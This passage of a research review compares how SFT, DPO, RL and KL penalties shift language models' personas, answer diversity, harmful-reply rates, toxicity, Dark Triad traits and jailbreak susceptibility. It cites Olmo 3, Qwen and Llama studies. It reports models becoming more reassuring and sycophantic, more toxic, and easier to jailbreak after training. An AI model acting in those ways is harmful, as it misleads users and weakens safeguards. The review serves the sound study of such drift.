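On PRISM, the post-trained models used more varied words to express more similar content. A measure of vocabulary diversity rose from 0.24 in the base to 0.72 after Think's SFT and 0.68 after Instruct's. Another measure uses a classifier to check whether answers to the same question contradict each other, with values above 1 indicating more contradiction than agreement. The base scored 1.09, Think 1.04 after SFT, and Instruct 0.93. Instruct had begun to take consistent positions on contested questions, as we would expect of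 a settled persona. Think still contradicted itself, but Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was expressing several viewpoints or was just incoherent.

Advice is closer to what people usually mean by a persona. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, gave the base and the Instruct checkpoints 1,652 situations in which someone needs advice. GPT-5.4-nano sorted the replies into five personas:

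- A Healer comforts people and supports their own judgment.
- A Stoic challenges them constructively.
- A Technician gives neutral, practical help.
- An Enabler comforts them but accepts unsupported claims or takes the decision away from them.
- A Doomer challenges them harshly and offers no way forward.

The base model replied as a Healer 26.9% of the time. The share was 70.2% after SFT, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% after RL. SFT accounts for 43 percentage points of the 47-point increase from the base to the final model.

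The Healer share rose over training with all three of Kumar and colleagues' judges, but the range of personas narrowed across the checkpoints with only one of them, GPT-5.4-nano. Kumar and colleagues measured this range with the exponential of the entropy of the persona shares, which is 1 if every reply has the same persona and 5 if all five are equally common. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the final Instruct model scored 2.33 and human replies scored 4.08. There is therefore good evidence that the model became more reassuring, but only weak evidence that it used a narrower range of personas.

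A third proxy is how the model expects an AI to sound. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The sensitivity measure, d′, compares how strongly a model favored the answer "AI" for AI texts and for human texts. A d′ of zero means the model cannot tell the two kinds of text apart, and a negative d′ means it favors "AI" more strongly for human texts.

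On newspaper articles, the Olmo 3 base had a d′ of 0.60, which fell to 0.08 after Think's SFT and to −0.28 after Instruct's. DPO and RL then changed Think's value very little, to 0.04. The older OLMo 2 showed the same pattern on textbook summaries, where d′ was −0.12 in the base, −0.50 after SFT, −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after RL.

Laubrock also tested the influence of SFT data directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 added judgments about whether a human or an AI wrote a news text. Adding correctly labeled judgments, about 9% of the examples, improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook texts but reversed them on chat messages, because the features that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in chats. A small part of an SFT dataset can therefore determine how a model judges AI writing, including in settings the data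 didn't cover.

### Smaller changes at DPO

DPO removed 23% of the base's diversity from Instruct but 4% from Think. Both lines used the same pool of prompts for DPO, but Instruct's data also included multi-turn conversations and preference pairs judged by GPT. Karouzos and colleagues think the starting point explains most of the difference, because Think had already lost so much diversity during SFT that DPO could remove little more. DPO slightly raised Think's diversity on three mathematics and code tasks.

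In the advice study, DPO raised the share of reassuring replies by 8 points, less than a fifth of the increase from SFT. Authorship judgments changed mainly at DPO in one case, Instruct on short chat messages, where d′ was −0.09 after SFT, close to the base's −0.05, and then fell to −0.30.

DPO may matter more for traits that these tests don't cover. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that resistance to being steered into malice or sycophancy appeared at the DPO stage in the same model family. Still, in all these results, most of the change came before RL.

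### RL after SFT and DPO

The RL stage raised Think's average diversity from 0.104 to 0.117 and lowered Instruct's from 0.119 to 0.107. These changes are only 4% of the base's value for Think and 5% for Instruct, partly because the models had little diversity left before RL. Relative to the models that entered RL, the changes are 13% for Think and 9% for Instruct.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the opposite directions to the state of each model before RL. They argue that Think's diversity had reached its minimum, so it had room to explore, whereas Instruct still had some diversity for RL to remove. The averages of 0.104 and 0.119 are too close for this to be convincing. A better explanation may be that Think reasons before it answers, since RL acts on both the reasoning and the answer, but the diversity measure covers only the answer.

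RL had a large effect on tasks close to its reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base's value, as the model settled on the most reliable kind of solution. On PRISM, the same training changed Instruct's diversity by only about 1% of the base's value. The score for consistency of positions also changed little, from 0.97 before RL to 0.95 after.

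RL could still have replaced one narrow range of answers with another. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that a diversity score wouldn't reveal this. The advice study is more informative here because it identifies which persona the model adopts. The Healer share fell by only 4.2 points during RL, so a wholesale replacement is unlikely, at least in advice.

RL can change a model's persona when the reward depends on persona. Kumar and colleagues trained the final Instruct model further, using GRPO with a reward for matching the persona of a human reply. The resulting model gave a suitable persona in 32.2% of situations, about the same as the 32.6% for a model trained with SFT on replies selected for the same quality. The small changes in Olmo 3's own RL stage are therefore probably due to its rewards, not to a general inability of RL to change how a model treats people.

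RL might also change so little because it comes last in both lines. In Apertus, which Laubrock also tested, RL came before DPO and still made little difference. The model's d′ on textbook summaries fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at SFT and was 0.00 after RL.

### RL directly from the base

RL-Zero is a better test of whether RL changes little only because earlier training stages have already made the changes. It starts from the base, which still has nearly all its diversity to lose and does not yet have the reassuring manner of the Instruct line. Even so, the six RL-Zero models kept 90–98% of the base's diversity on PRISM. On creative writing they kept 97–101%, while the final Think and Instruct models kept about 37%.

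The RL-Zero models' answers also stayed close to the base's in quality. A judge preferred their PRISM answers to the base's in 52–63% of comparisons, depending on the model, compared with 91% for the final Instruct model and 94% for the final Think model. Their WildBench scores were between −2.0 and −0.2, far below the 4.3 that Think reached after SFT alone. These results don't suggest that RL-Zero by itself produced a helpful assistant's manner.

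The models retained 93% of the base's diversity on average, but some tasks showed large changes. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, diversity fell from 0.319 in the base to 0.178 for the code model, 0.176 for the instruction-following model and 0.155 for the general model. The mathematics model stayed at 0.309. The instruction-following model kept 99% of the base's diversity on average only because its diversity rose on other tasks. It doubled on CRUXEval, where models predict the output of short programs.

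Two other results make the fall on Alpaca harder to interpret. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set of 16 contains, barely changed, from 2.2 in the base to between 2.0 and 2.1 in these three models. This would happen if the base mixed two very different kinds of response, such as proper answers and stray text, and RL made one of them rarer. The general and instruction-following models also had about the same diversity, but the judge preferred the general model's answers to the base's 77% of the time and the instruction-following model's only 33% of the time.

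The RL-Zero models may also be close to the base because training changed them little, as measured by these tests. The base answered 56.0% of GSM8K problems correctly, and the RL-Zero models answered between 49.8% and 61.0%. Since their mathematics barely improved, these results cannot show that the persona stays the same when reasoning improves greatly. Zero-RL models also depend heavily on the prompt template, so the test prompts may not have brought out everything the models had learned.

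The longer code run is the most useful exception. It solved 66.5% of the programming problems in HumanEval on the first attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base and 2.7% for the shorter run. Its diversity was 0.394 on PRISM, close to the base's 0.408, and 0.314 on Alpaca. Training greatly changed how this model programmed, but its answers to other questions remained about as varied as before. However, its success rate on MBPP, another programming test, rose only from 23.9% to 25.4%, so much of the HumanEval gain may come from learning to present code in the expected form.

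### Reasoning before answering

Think and Instruct have different training data, and Think also writes out its reasoning before answering, while Instruct replies directly. A difference between their final models' test results may therefore come from Think's extra reasoning during the test rather than from a difference in persona.

The study of gambles illustrates the problem. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 language models choose between two uncertain payoffs, such as a 70% chance of $100 and another option. They varied the order of the options, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, whether the model saw the probabilities or a list of past outcomes, and whether it had to explain its choice. They correlated each model's choices with those of 360 people and with those of an ideal agent that always takes the higher expected payoff.

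Reasoning models behaved much like the ideal agent and mostly ignored order and framing, while conversational models were sensitive to both. Among the leading commercial and open models, the correlation with the ideal agent was 0.86 or higher for reasoning models and below 0.5 for conversational ones. Olmo 3 7B Think was likewise closer to the ideal agent than Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Think also resembled the human participants slightly more than Instruct did, whereas in other families the reasoning models usually resembled them less.

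Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups and that other parts of the training pipeline have limited impact. This fits the idea that DPO and RL have little effect on Olmo 3's risk attitudes. But Instruct is harder to explain. Its SFT started from a model trained on reasoning traces, and it later went through the same RL stage as Think. Despite this training in mathematical reasoning, it chose like a conversational model. Either its own SFT reversed the effect of the earlier reasoning training, or a model's choices depend on whether it works through the problem first.

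A model that calculates expected payoffs will naturally choose like an ideal agent, which would reflect mathematical skill more than an attitude to risk. But models were typically closest to the ideal agent when they gave a one-sentence explanation rather than when the researchers asked for a mathematical one, which doesn't fit this account well. The test also limited each response to 1,024 tokens and discarded responses without a valid choice, which may have excluded some of Think's longer calculations.

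To test whether Think's low diversity comes from its weights or from reasoning before it answers, Karouzos and colleagues started each response with an empty reasoning block, so that the model had to answer at once. On PRISM, the final Think model's diversity was 0.102 without reasoning and 0.091 with it, compared with 0.408 for the base model. The narrowing on value questions therefore lies in the model's weights rather than in the reasoning step. Applying the same method to the gambles would show whether Think makes the same choices without its calculations.

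Their results for summaries don't support their conclusion that suppressing the reasoning never restores diversity. Suppressing it doubled diversity on summaries of Reddit posts from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and diversity also rose sharply on two sets of news articles. But quality fell. On one of the news sets, a judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. Some of the recovered diversity probably comes from bad summaries.

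The prompt format creates a similar difficulty. On textbook summaries, the final Think model had a d′ of 0.39 with a plain prompt and −0.32 with its chat template. The first value is unreliable because the model assigned only about 30% of its probability to the two permitted answers. Even so, comparing a base model in a plain prompt with a chat model in its own template would mix the effects of training and format. Laubrock avoided this in his main tests by using the same plain prompt for both. The diversity study sampled all models at a temperature of 0.6, although the base's developers recommend 1.0. The base would probably have been more diverse at 1.0, so the diversity lost at SFT may be larger than reported.

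### No run with a KL penalty

None of the RL runs in these comparisons used a KL penalty, so they can't show what adding one would do. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that RL without a KL penalty can partly reverse the narrowing from DPO, and that removing the penalty may be necessary to keep models more diverse. But their data don't isolate the effect of removing it. Without a penalty, diversity rose during RL in Think and fell in Instruct. RL-Zero's higher diversity is more simply explained by its skipping SFT and DPO.

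The advice study gives a rough idea of how much drift a penalty could have prevented. If we count each reply only as Healer or not, the Healer share fell from 78.2% before RL to 74.0% after it, a divergence of 0.005 nats from the model before RL. The final model's divergence from the base is 0.48 nats, about a hundred times larger. With the model from just before RL as the reference and a β of 0.04, the penalty for the change during RL would be 0.0002, tiny compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

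This calculation covers one trait on prompts about advice, and a real penalty would apply to every token of the responses to the training prompts. The penalty could still have mattered on mathematics, where Instruct lost much of its remaining diversity. It might also matter in longer runs or with rewards that favor a particular manner. To find out, researchers would have to repeat an Olmo 3 RL stage with and without the penalty, which is feasible because the developers released the data, the code and the pre-RL checkpoint.

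## Before-and-after tests of reasoning RL from base and chat models

The simplest test of persona drift compares a model after RL with the model it was trained from. Cho and colleagues ran this test on harmful requests, starting from both base and chat models, and found almost no change on average. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, reported that RL models write more toxic text and agree with more stereotypes than chat models. Oh and colleagues tested how well a chat model stays in character after RL.

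Unlike the Olmo 3 developers, Cho and colleagues used a KL penalty in the runs they trained themselves, as did Oh and colleagues. Neither group repeated a run without the penalty.

### Harmful requests, split by starting model

Cho and colleagues compared six RL models with their starting models. Three were existing releases, including two from SimpleRL-Zoo, a collection of zero-RL models. The researchers trained the other three, with β at 0.0001 for the two 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

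Each model answered 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets, including 1,000 from BeaverTails. A HarmBench classifier labeled each reply as harmful or not, and another model scored it from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful). Over all six runs, the share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points and the average score by 0.019. Cho and colleagues conclude that reasoning RL maintains safety guardrails.

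The picture changes when the results are split by starting model:

| Starting model | RL run | Harmful rate on BeaverTails | Change on all prompts (points) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | SimpleRL-Zoo, mathematics | 0.261 → 0.282 | +2.6 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | SimpleRL-Zoo, mathematics | 0.626 → 0.526 | −8.8 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | Cho and colleagues, mathematics | 0.626 → 0.380 | −20.4 | −0.09 |
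| Qwen2.5-7B chat | CodeR1, code | 0.143 → 0.149 | +0.6 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | Cho and colleagues, mathematics | 0.143 → 0.171 | +2.3 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | Cho and colleagues, mathematics | 0.099 → 0.157 | +4.0 | +0.19 |

The last two columns combine the published results for the five datasets, weighting each dataset by its number of prompts. They average −3.3 points and −0.02, almost exactly the published pooled figures.

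The rate of harmful replies falls on average only because of the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without them, it rises by an average of 2.4 points. It rises in all three runs from chat models, the runs that had an assistant persona to lose. The average score barely changes, although code training lowered the score by 0.21 and training the 32-billion-parameter model raised it by 0.19.

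Some of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. If we treat the replies before and after training as independent samples, the changes on BeaverTails and their standard errors are:

- +2.1 ± 2.0 points for the Qwen2.5-7B base model
- −10.0 ± 2.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the SimpleRL-Zoo run
- +2.8 ± 1.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter chat model trained on mathematics
- +5.8 ± 1.5 points for the 32-billion-parameter chat model

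Only the second and last of these are clearly larger than their errors. The true errors may be somewhat smaller because each model answered the same prompts before and after training. But the errors reflect only the choice of prompts, and a second training run with a different random seed might have given another result. The smaller datasets are much noisier. On 40 controversial prompts, the harmful rate of the 32-billion-parameter chat model fell from 5% to 2.5%, a difference of one reply.

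The study's significance test covers only whether harm increased in the pooled data, so it doesn't settle the matter. Its p-value of 1.000 for the harmful rate reflects the large falls in runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and doesn't show whether harm increased in a particular chat model.

Those falls may not mean that the model became more cautious. The largest, 20.4 points, came in a run that used REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO, but the run's average harmfulness score hardly changed. HarmBench's instructions to the classifier exclude vague or very short replies from the count, so the model may have become less thorough in its harmful answers. It also scored lower than its starting model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems (57.8% against 63.6%). The table of reasoning results lists this run under the 7-billion-parameter chat model, but the list of models gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B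 as its starting model, and the pooled averages are consistent only with that starting model.

The closest comparison of a base start with a chat start uses GRPO runs on mathematics from the Qwen2.5-7B base and chat models. The base model's harmful rate on BeaverTails was 11.8 points higher than the chat model's before RL and 11.1 points higher afterwards. The changes in the two models' rates therefore differed by 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.6, so there is no sign that either model drifted more than the other.

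Across all the GRPO runs, the starting model predicts the final harmful rate far better than whether the model had RL. The starting models' harmful rates on BeaverTails range from 9.9% to 62.6%, while GRPO changed no model's rate by more than 10 points. The SimpleRL-Zoo version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell to 52.6% but still gave harmful replies about three times as often as any of the models that started from a chat model.

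### Testing chat models without their chat template

In their safety tests, Cho and colleagues labeled the user's request and the assistant's reply in plain text instead of using Qwen's chat template, and began the reply with "Let's think step by step". They chose this format to avoid system messages and special markers that might suppress harmful replies. Their training prompts had the same format.

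This tests base and chat models under the same conditions, but it doesn't show how a chat model behaves in normal use. A chat model learned its assistant persona in its own template and may refuse more readily there. The fixed opening may also make refusal less likely, because it starts the reply as if answering the question. The rates of harmful replies before RL, 14.3% and 9.9%, could therefore be higher than in ordinary conversations with these models.

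Testing in the plain format could have overstated the drift that users would see, because RL used that format and may have changed the model's behavior most there. It could also have understated the drift if the format had already removed much of the model's caution, leaving less for RL to damage. Cho and colleagues found that dropping the "Let's think step by step" opening changed the harmfulness scores of their 32-billion-parameter RL model, but they did not repeat the before-and-after comparison in the chat template.

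### Drift in relation to what the model learned

A model may keep its persona because training did little to it. The chat models that Cho and colleagues trained hardly improved at mathematics. On MATH500, the smaller model went from 77.2% to 76.2% and the larger from 81.6% to 82.2%. On AIME 2024, the smaller solved about two more problems and the larger one more. Small changes in safety after such runs don't show that the persona would survive training that taught the model much more. The larger model's result is also less reassuring than it looks, because its harmful rate on BeaverTails rose by more than half while its mathematics barely changed.

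The same difference complicates the study's comparison of RL with SFT. The SFT models s1.1 and OpenThinker, both fine-tuned from the 32-billion-parameter chat model on reasoning examples, gave harmful replies to 50.3% and 27.5% of BeaverTails prompts, compared with 15.7% for the RL model. But SFT also raised AIME scores from 13.3% to 53.3% and 60.0%, while RL raised them only to 16.7%. The SFT models may have drifted further partly because they learned more.

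Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared RL and SFT at more similar levels of skill. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, using GRPO with a reward for correct answers in one run and SFT on a larger model's solutions in others. RL raised the AIME 2024 score from 13.0% to 55.7%, and SFT on solutions with long reasoning raised it to 52.0%. The study did not test persona, but it measured how training changed responses to ordinary requests.

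On the instruction-following test IFEval, the base model scored 69.2%, the RL model 70.0%, and the model trained by SFT with long reasoning 42.3%. The researchers also had each trained model write a response, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token. In an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting, only 14 tokens from the RL model had a different rank in the base model, compared with 158 from an SFT model. The SFT model's shifted tokens included many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", a habit from mathematics that the email didn't need.

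Olmo 3's RL-Zero models stayed close to their base, but they also improved little at mathematics. Huan and colleagues partly fill this gap by showing that a base model can improve greatly while its writing on other tasks stays close to what it would have written before training. If that base model lacked a settled assistant persona, a change this small probably didn't give it one.

The evidence from activations is less favorable to RL. On tasks that need little reasoning, which are the closest to ordinary conversation, the model's average activations moved almost as far after RL (36.9 units) as after SFT with long reasoning (38.2). On mathematics, they moved 8.5 units after RL and 19.2 after SFT. Counts of changed tokens can also miss a change in persona that depends on a few opening words.

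### Toxicity, stereotypes and the wrong starting point

Kini and colleagues gave models the beginnings of about 1,200 offensive texts and asked for continuations of about 150 words. They scored the continuations for toxicity with the Perspective API, an automated service. With a neutral system prompt, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for chat models and 31.4% for the models they class as GRPO models. With a system prompt forbidding toxic content, the averages were 13.5% and 20.9%, respectively.

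The 17.7% is the average for all five chat models in the toxicity tests, including three that have no GRPO counterpart. The two chat models paired with GRPO models averaged 9.7%, counting one of them twice because it is the baseline for two GRPO models. The GRPO models were about 22 points more toxic than their named baselines, a larger gap than the one between the headline figures.

Kini and colleagues measured stereotyping by asking models whether they agreed with prejudiced statements and having a judge model label the responses. On neutral prompts, the average stereotyping rate was 4.9% for chat models and 14.4% for GRPO models. Nearly all of this increase came from DeepScaleR-1.5B, which scored 43.0%, while the other two GRPO models scored 0% and 0.2%. When a system prompt told the models to ignore content policies but did not name a group to attack, all three GRPO models stereotyped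 more than their baselines, by 5 to 17 percentage points.

These comparisons show the effect of RL only if the GRPO models started from the chat models they are paired with. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, this is unlikely. Its results are much closer to those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1:

| Measure (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B |
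|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral prompt | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, prompt asking for toxic text | 27.5 | 36.4 | 36.2 |
| Toxicity, prompt forbidding it | 10.5 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Stereotyping, neutral prompt | 16.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Stereotyping, no group named | 6.0 | 25.0 | 22.8 |
| Refusal to judge simple moral questions | 0.0 | 49.8 | 46.4 |

The simplest explanation is that DeepScaleR's RL started from the distilled model. Similar scores don't prove this, but if RL had started from the chat model, two very different kinds of training would have changed that model in almost the same way. If RL did start from the distilled model, it changed toxicity by less than one point under all three prompts, and most of the increase over the chat model's scores was not due to RL.

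The same explanation probably applies to DeepCoder, a pair of models trained on code. Kini and colleagues found that DeepCoder-1.5B was about as toxic as DeepScaleR and took this as evidence that GRPO itself raises toxicity, whatever kind of problems the model is trained on. But DeepCoder-1.5B's score of 23.9% is also very close to the distilled model's 23.3%, so a shared ancestor would explain the result equally well. In the stereotyping tests, DeepCoder-14B was also closer to the distilled model of its size than to the chat model.

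The remaining two models have different problems. Oh and colleagues, citing Qwen's developers, report that the smaller Qwen3 models were distilled from larger ones and had no further post-training, so Qwen3-4B with thinking enabled is not a GRPO model in the sense that the comparison needs. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 has the same version number as its baseline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which suggests that the two are sibling releases. The study therefore has no GRPO model whose named baseline is clearly its starting model.

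Kini and colleagues also report that safety fell from 80% to 20% on a set of harmful requests. That comparison is between distilled and chat models, and includes no GRPO models.

### KL distances from the chat model

Kini and colleagues also measured how far the 1.5-billion-parameter models lie from the Qwen2.5 chat model. They sampled responses from each trained model and compared their log-probabilities under the two models, which estimates KL(trained model ‖ chat model). For comparison, they measured how far the chat model lies from its own base model. The results with neutral prompts were:

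| Comparison | News questions | Moral questions | Offensive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, from its base | 13.4 | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, from the chat model | 8.5 | 19.3 | 345.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from the chat model | 12.3 | 26.6 | 357.4 |
| s1.1-1.5B, from the chat model | 294.3 | 409.6 | 474.2 |

DeepScaleR is again close to the distilled model, within 4% on offensive text, so its distance from the chat model doesn't measure how far RL moved it. Measuring that would require using the distilled model as the reference instead.

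The distances also depend on response length, because the divergence adds up over tokens. The news questions ask for an exact answer, while the toxicity prompts ask for about 150 words. Kini and colleagues point out that changes in the reasoning before an answer can produce a large divergence even if the answer stays the same. Their toxicity scores cover only the final text, so a large KL distance on toxicity prompts may partly reflect changes in the unscored reasoning.

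This also makes their figures hard to compare with those of Huan and colleagues, who compared token distributions and found that their RL model diverged from its base by 0.084 on MATH500 and 0.019 on IFEval. If these are averages per token, 0.019 comes to 5.7 over a 300-token response. An SFT model trained on solutions without long reasoning diverged much more, by 0.372 and 0.283, although it reached only 16.0% on AIME.

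### Staying in character

Oh and colleagues provide the clearest case of RL from a known chat model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K school math problems using GRPO with a KL penalty, but do not state the penalty's coefficient. They then tested it with PersonaGym, in which a model plays assigned characters and judge models rate its responses. They also trained a version with PerMix-RLVR, which adds persona prompts to the problems. None of the training personas appeared in the tests.

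| PersonaGym measure | Before RL | Standard RL | RL with persona prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona consistency | 3.19 | 3.06 | 3.41 |
| Linguistic habits | 2.44 | 2.13 | 2.44 |
| Expected action | 2.69 | 2.84 | 2.97 |
| Action justification | 2.59 | 2.66 | 2.53 |
| Toxicity control | 2.91 | 3.25 | 3.03 |
| Mean | 2.76 | 2.79 | 2.87 |

The researchers focus on persona consistency, which measures whether the model keeps its assigned identity when asked about it. This score fell slightly after standard RL, and the score for linguistic habits (tone, jargon and style) fell more than twice as much. The other three scores improved, so the average hardly changed. Standard RL seems to have made the model sound less like its characters without making it worse at choosing what they would do.

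Oh and colleagues give no error bars, but the scores for individual measures all fit averages of 32 whole-number ratings, which would be one from each of two judges for each of 16 personas. If so, persona consistency fell by a total of four points summed over all 32 ratings, which could easily be chance, and linguistic habits fell by ten. Using persona prompts in training raised the consistency total by 11 points over standard RL, but by only seven over the original model.

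One example shows the kind of change the scores may reflect. The researchers told the models to act as a kindergartener and asked for the distance between two points on a graph. The original model replied that its teacher had taught it only the numbers up to ten, and offered to help with something else. The standard RL model began with the same words, then continued "Oh wait, I think I know what you want" and tried to work out the distance. It kept the child's voice but had become less likely to leave a problem unsolved.

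RL also made the model's accuracy depend less on the persona prompt. On MATH500, the starting model solved 46.0% of problems with the best of the 16 personas and 28.6% with the worst. After standard RL, these figures were 49.6% and 34.0%. After RL with persona prompts, they were 48.6% and 41.0%. The model trained with persona prompts also stayed in character best, so it does not seem to have become more accurate in roles such as a kindergartener by ignoring them.

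Fine-tuning results suggest how both can improve. When Oh and colleagues added persona prompts to SFT but kept the ordinary solutions as targets, persona consistency fell to 2.88. When they had another model rewrite the solutions in each persona's style, it rose to 3.31. Training on the ordinary solutions teaches the model to ignore the persona prompt. In RL, the model writes its own solutions, so a correct answer in character earns the full reward. The KL penalty also compares the model with a reference model that has the same persona prompt and tends to answer in character.

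The KL penalty could explain why the model kept its ability to play roles, but not why consistency rose above its original level. No run omitted the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. Training only small added matrices and leaving the original weights frozen may also have limited drift. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by only about four points, so the amount of learning was also modest.

### Why the results on toxicity and harm disagree

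Differences in starting models explain much of the disagreement between Cho and colleagues and Kini and colleagues. Cho and colleagues compared RL models with the models they were trained from, whereas Kini and colleagues probably compared several of theirs with chat models that were not their starting points.

In both studies, versions of s1.1, which was trained by SFT on reasoning examples, produced more harmful or toxic output than the chat models. The 32-billion-parameter version gave harmful replies to 50.3% of BeaverTails prompts, compared with 9.9% for the chat model. The 1.5-billion-parameter version had a toxicity of 40.4%, compared with 11.9%. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 also trains a model on another model's reasoning, so the two studies are consistent if the toxicity of DeepScaleR and DeepCoder came from that distillation.

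But distillation doesn't always increase toxicity. The distilled Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were less toxic than the chat models of the same size, by 17 and 5 points. The chat models' toxicity ranged from 8% to 33%, so a reasoning model can look better or worse depending on which chat model it is compared with. Size may matter too. The toxicity comparison for GRPO models covers only those with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, while Cho and colleagues tested models with 7 and 32 billion.

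The prompts and measures also differ. Kini and colleagues used system messages and asked models to continue text that was already offensive, so a model could score badly by following the request closely. Cho and colleagues asked for harmful content in a plain format. A model could therefore become coarser in the first test without becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests in the second.

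The closest thing to a shared test is a set of 178 hate-speech instructions in Cho and colleagues' study. On these, the rate of harmful responses was the same before and after RL on mathematics for both chat models, at 10.1% for one and 6.7% for the other. Oh and colleagues found that toxicity control improved after RL from a chat model. Neither result suggests that RL on mathematics by itself makes a chat model more toxic. But these runs were short and taught the models little mathematics, so they don't show what longer training would do.

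### No test of both choices together

None of these four studies trains both a base model and a chat model with and without a KL penalty, then measures persona. Cho and colleagues come closest, since they include both kinds of starting model. But in the runs they trained, β varied only with model size, and they had no run with β at zero. Their larger chat model had the higher β and the larger increase in harmful replies. Because the models also differed in size, this can't show that the penalty caused the increase.

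Testing whether the KL penalty matters more for a chat model than for a base model would require four runs, with and without the penalty from each starting model. The test would compare the effect of removing the penalty in the chat runs with the effect in the base runs. With 1,000 prompts per model and harmful rates like those of the 7-billion-parameter models above, the difference between the two effects would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. A difference smaller than about five points would be hard to distinguish from chance, even before accounting for variation between training runs. Most of the changes that Cho and colleagues measured from chat models were smaller than that, so a useful experiment would need several runs of each kind or many more prompts.

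## Experiments that vary the KL penalty or measure distance from the starting model

A few experiments compare training with and without a KL penalty, or measure how far training moves a model from its starting point. Only one scores personality traits, and it trains on fixed examples rather than with RL. The RL experiments measure general benchmarks, safety, chat quality or the variety of correct solutions.

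### Dark traits after fine-tuning

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained chat models with six objectives on the same data. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The data were GSM8K mathematics problems or questions on engineering, law or cybersecurity. They froze the original weights, trained small added matrices, and stopped each run after a fixed number of tokens between 25,000 and 800,000.

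They measured persona with test questions on the Dark Triad, the psychological name for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. A model's score is the probability that it gives the answer typical of the trait. They also tried five jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The table shows the results for Llama on GSM8K, with jailbreak success averaged over all training budgets:

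| Objective | How it trains | Dark Triad drift at large budgets | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | On fixed solutions | Strongest | 8.5% ± 1.2 |
| DPO | On preferred and rejected responses | Clear | 9.1% ± 1.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | SFT, with half the prompts openly asking for bad behavior | Clear, close to SFT | 10.1% ± 1.4 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | SFT, with a tag before each prompt such as "safe" | Reduced | 9.5% ± 1.4 |
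| ORPO | SFT plus a preference for safe responses over unsafe ones | Not significant | 6.8% ± 1.0 |
| KL-regularized | Adds a KL penalty towards the starting model | Not significant | 11.5% ± 1.6 |

At small and medium budgets, most changes in the Dark Triad scores were within the margin of error for every objective. Drift became pronounced between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, but the models trained with the KL penalty stayed statistically indistinguishable from the starting model throughout. Qwen and Gemma models showed similar patterns. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias mostly stayed stable, so the drift affected particular traits and didn't make the model worse in general.

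This is the most direct evidence that a KL penalty can preserve a chat model's persona. But ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) was equally stable without a reference model, so the penalty isn't the only way to get this result. The stable models may also have learned less. With 800,000 tokens, ORPO reached 60.0% on GSM8K while inoculation prompting reached 73.5%, and Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the gains with the KL penalty as conservative. They compared the runs at equal token counts, but comparing them at equal accuracy would show whether the penalty protects the persona or only slows training.

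The jailbreak results don't support a broad protective effect, although Vennemeyer and colleagues write that KL regularization limits the growth of vulnerability. On GSM8K, the KL-regularized models had the highest average jailbreak success rate of the six objectives, and their margin of error doesn't overlap with that of SFT. On the other three datasets, the objectives differed by less than two points. A model's answers to a personality questionnaire can therefore stay the same while the model becomes easier to jailbreak.

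The published formula for KL regularization subtracts the penalty from a loss that training minimizes, which would reward the model for moving away from its starting point. This is probably a misprint, since the models trained with KL regularization stayed so stable. The published formula for DPO leaves out the frozen reference copy of the model that DPO normally uses. If the code did the same, the drift under DPO is weak evidence about DPO as developers usually run it.

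### Whether this carries over to reasoning RL

The penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, the same as for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so it is surprising that it made a visible difference. If SFT raises the probability of writing a solution like the one in the training set from 10% in the starting model to 100%, the loss falls by log 10, about 2.3 nats, and the divergence from the starting model rises by the same amount. The penalty then offsets only a thousandth of the reduction in loss.

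Even a penalty this small could affect which solution training reaches when several fit the data equally well, as a tiny β does in the exact solution for RL. But the training prompts were questions on subjects such as arithmetic and law, so the penalty didn't directly measure changes on questions about manipulation or vanity. Vennemeyer and colleagues treat their explanations of the stability as hypotheses.

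The larger obstacle is that SFT and RL train the model on different text. SFT pulls the model towards solutions that someone else wrote, including their style. In reasoning RL, the model trains on its own solutions, written mostly in its own voice, so a penalty may have less drift to prevent. This fits the findings of Cho and colleagues and of Huan and colleagues that SFT changed models more than RL did.

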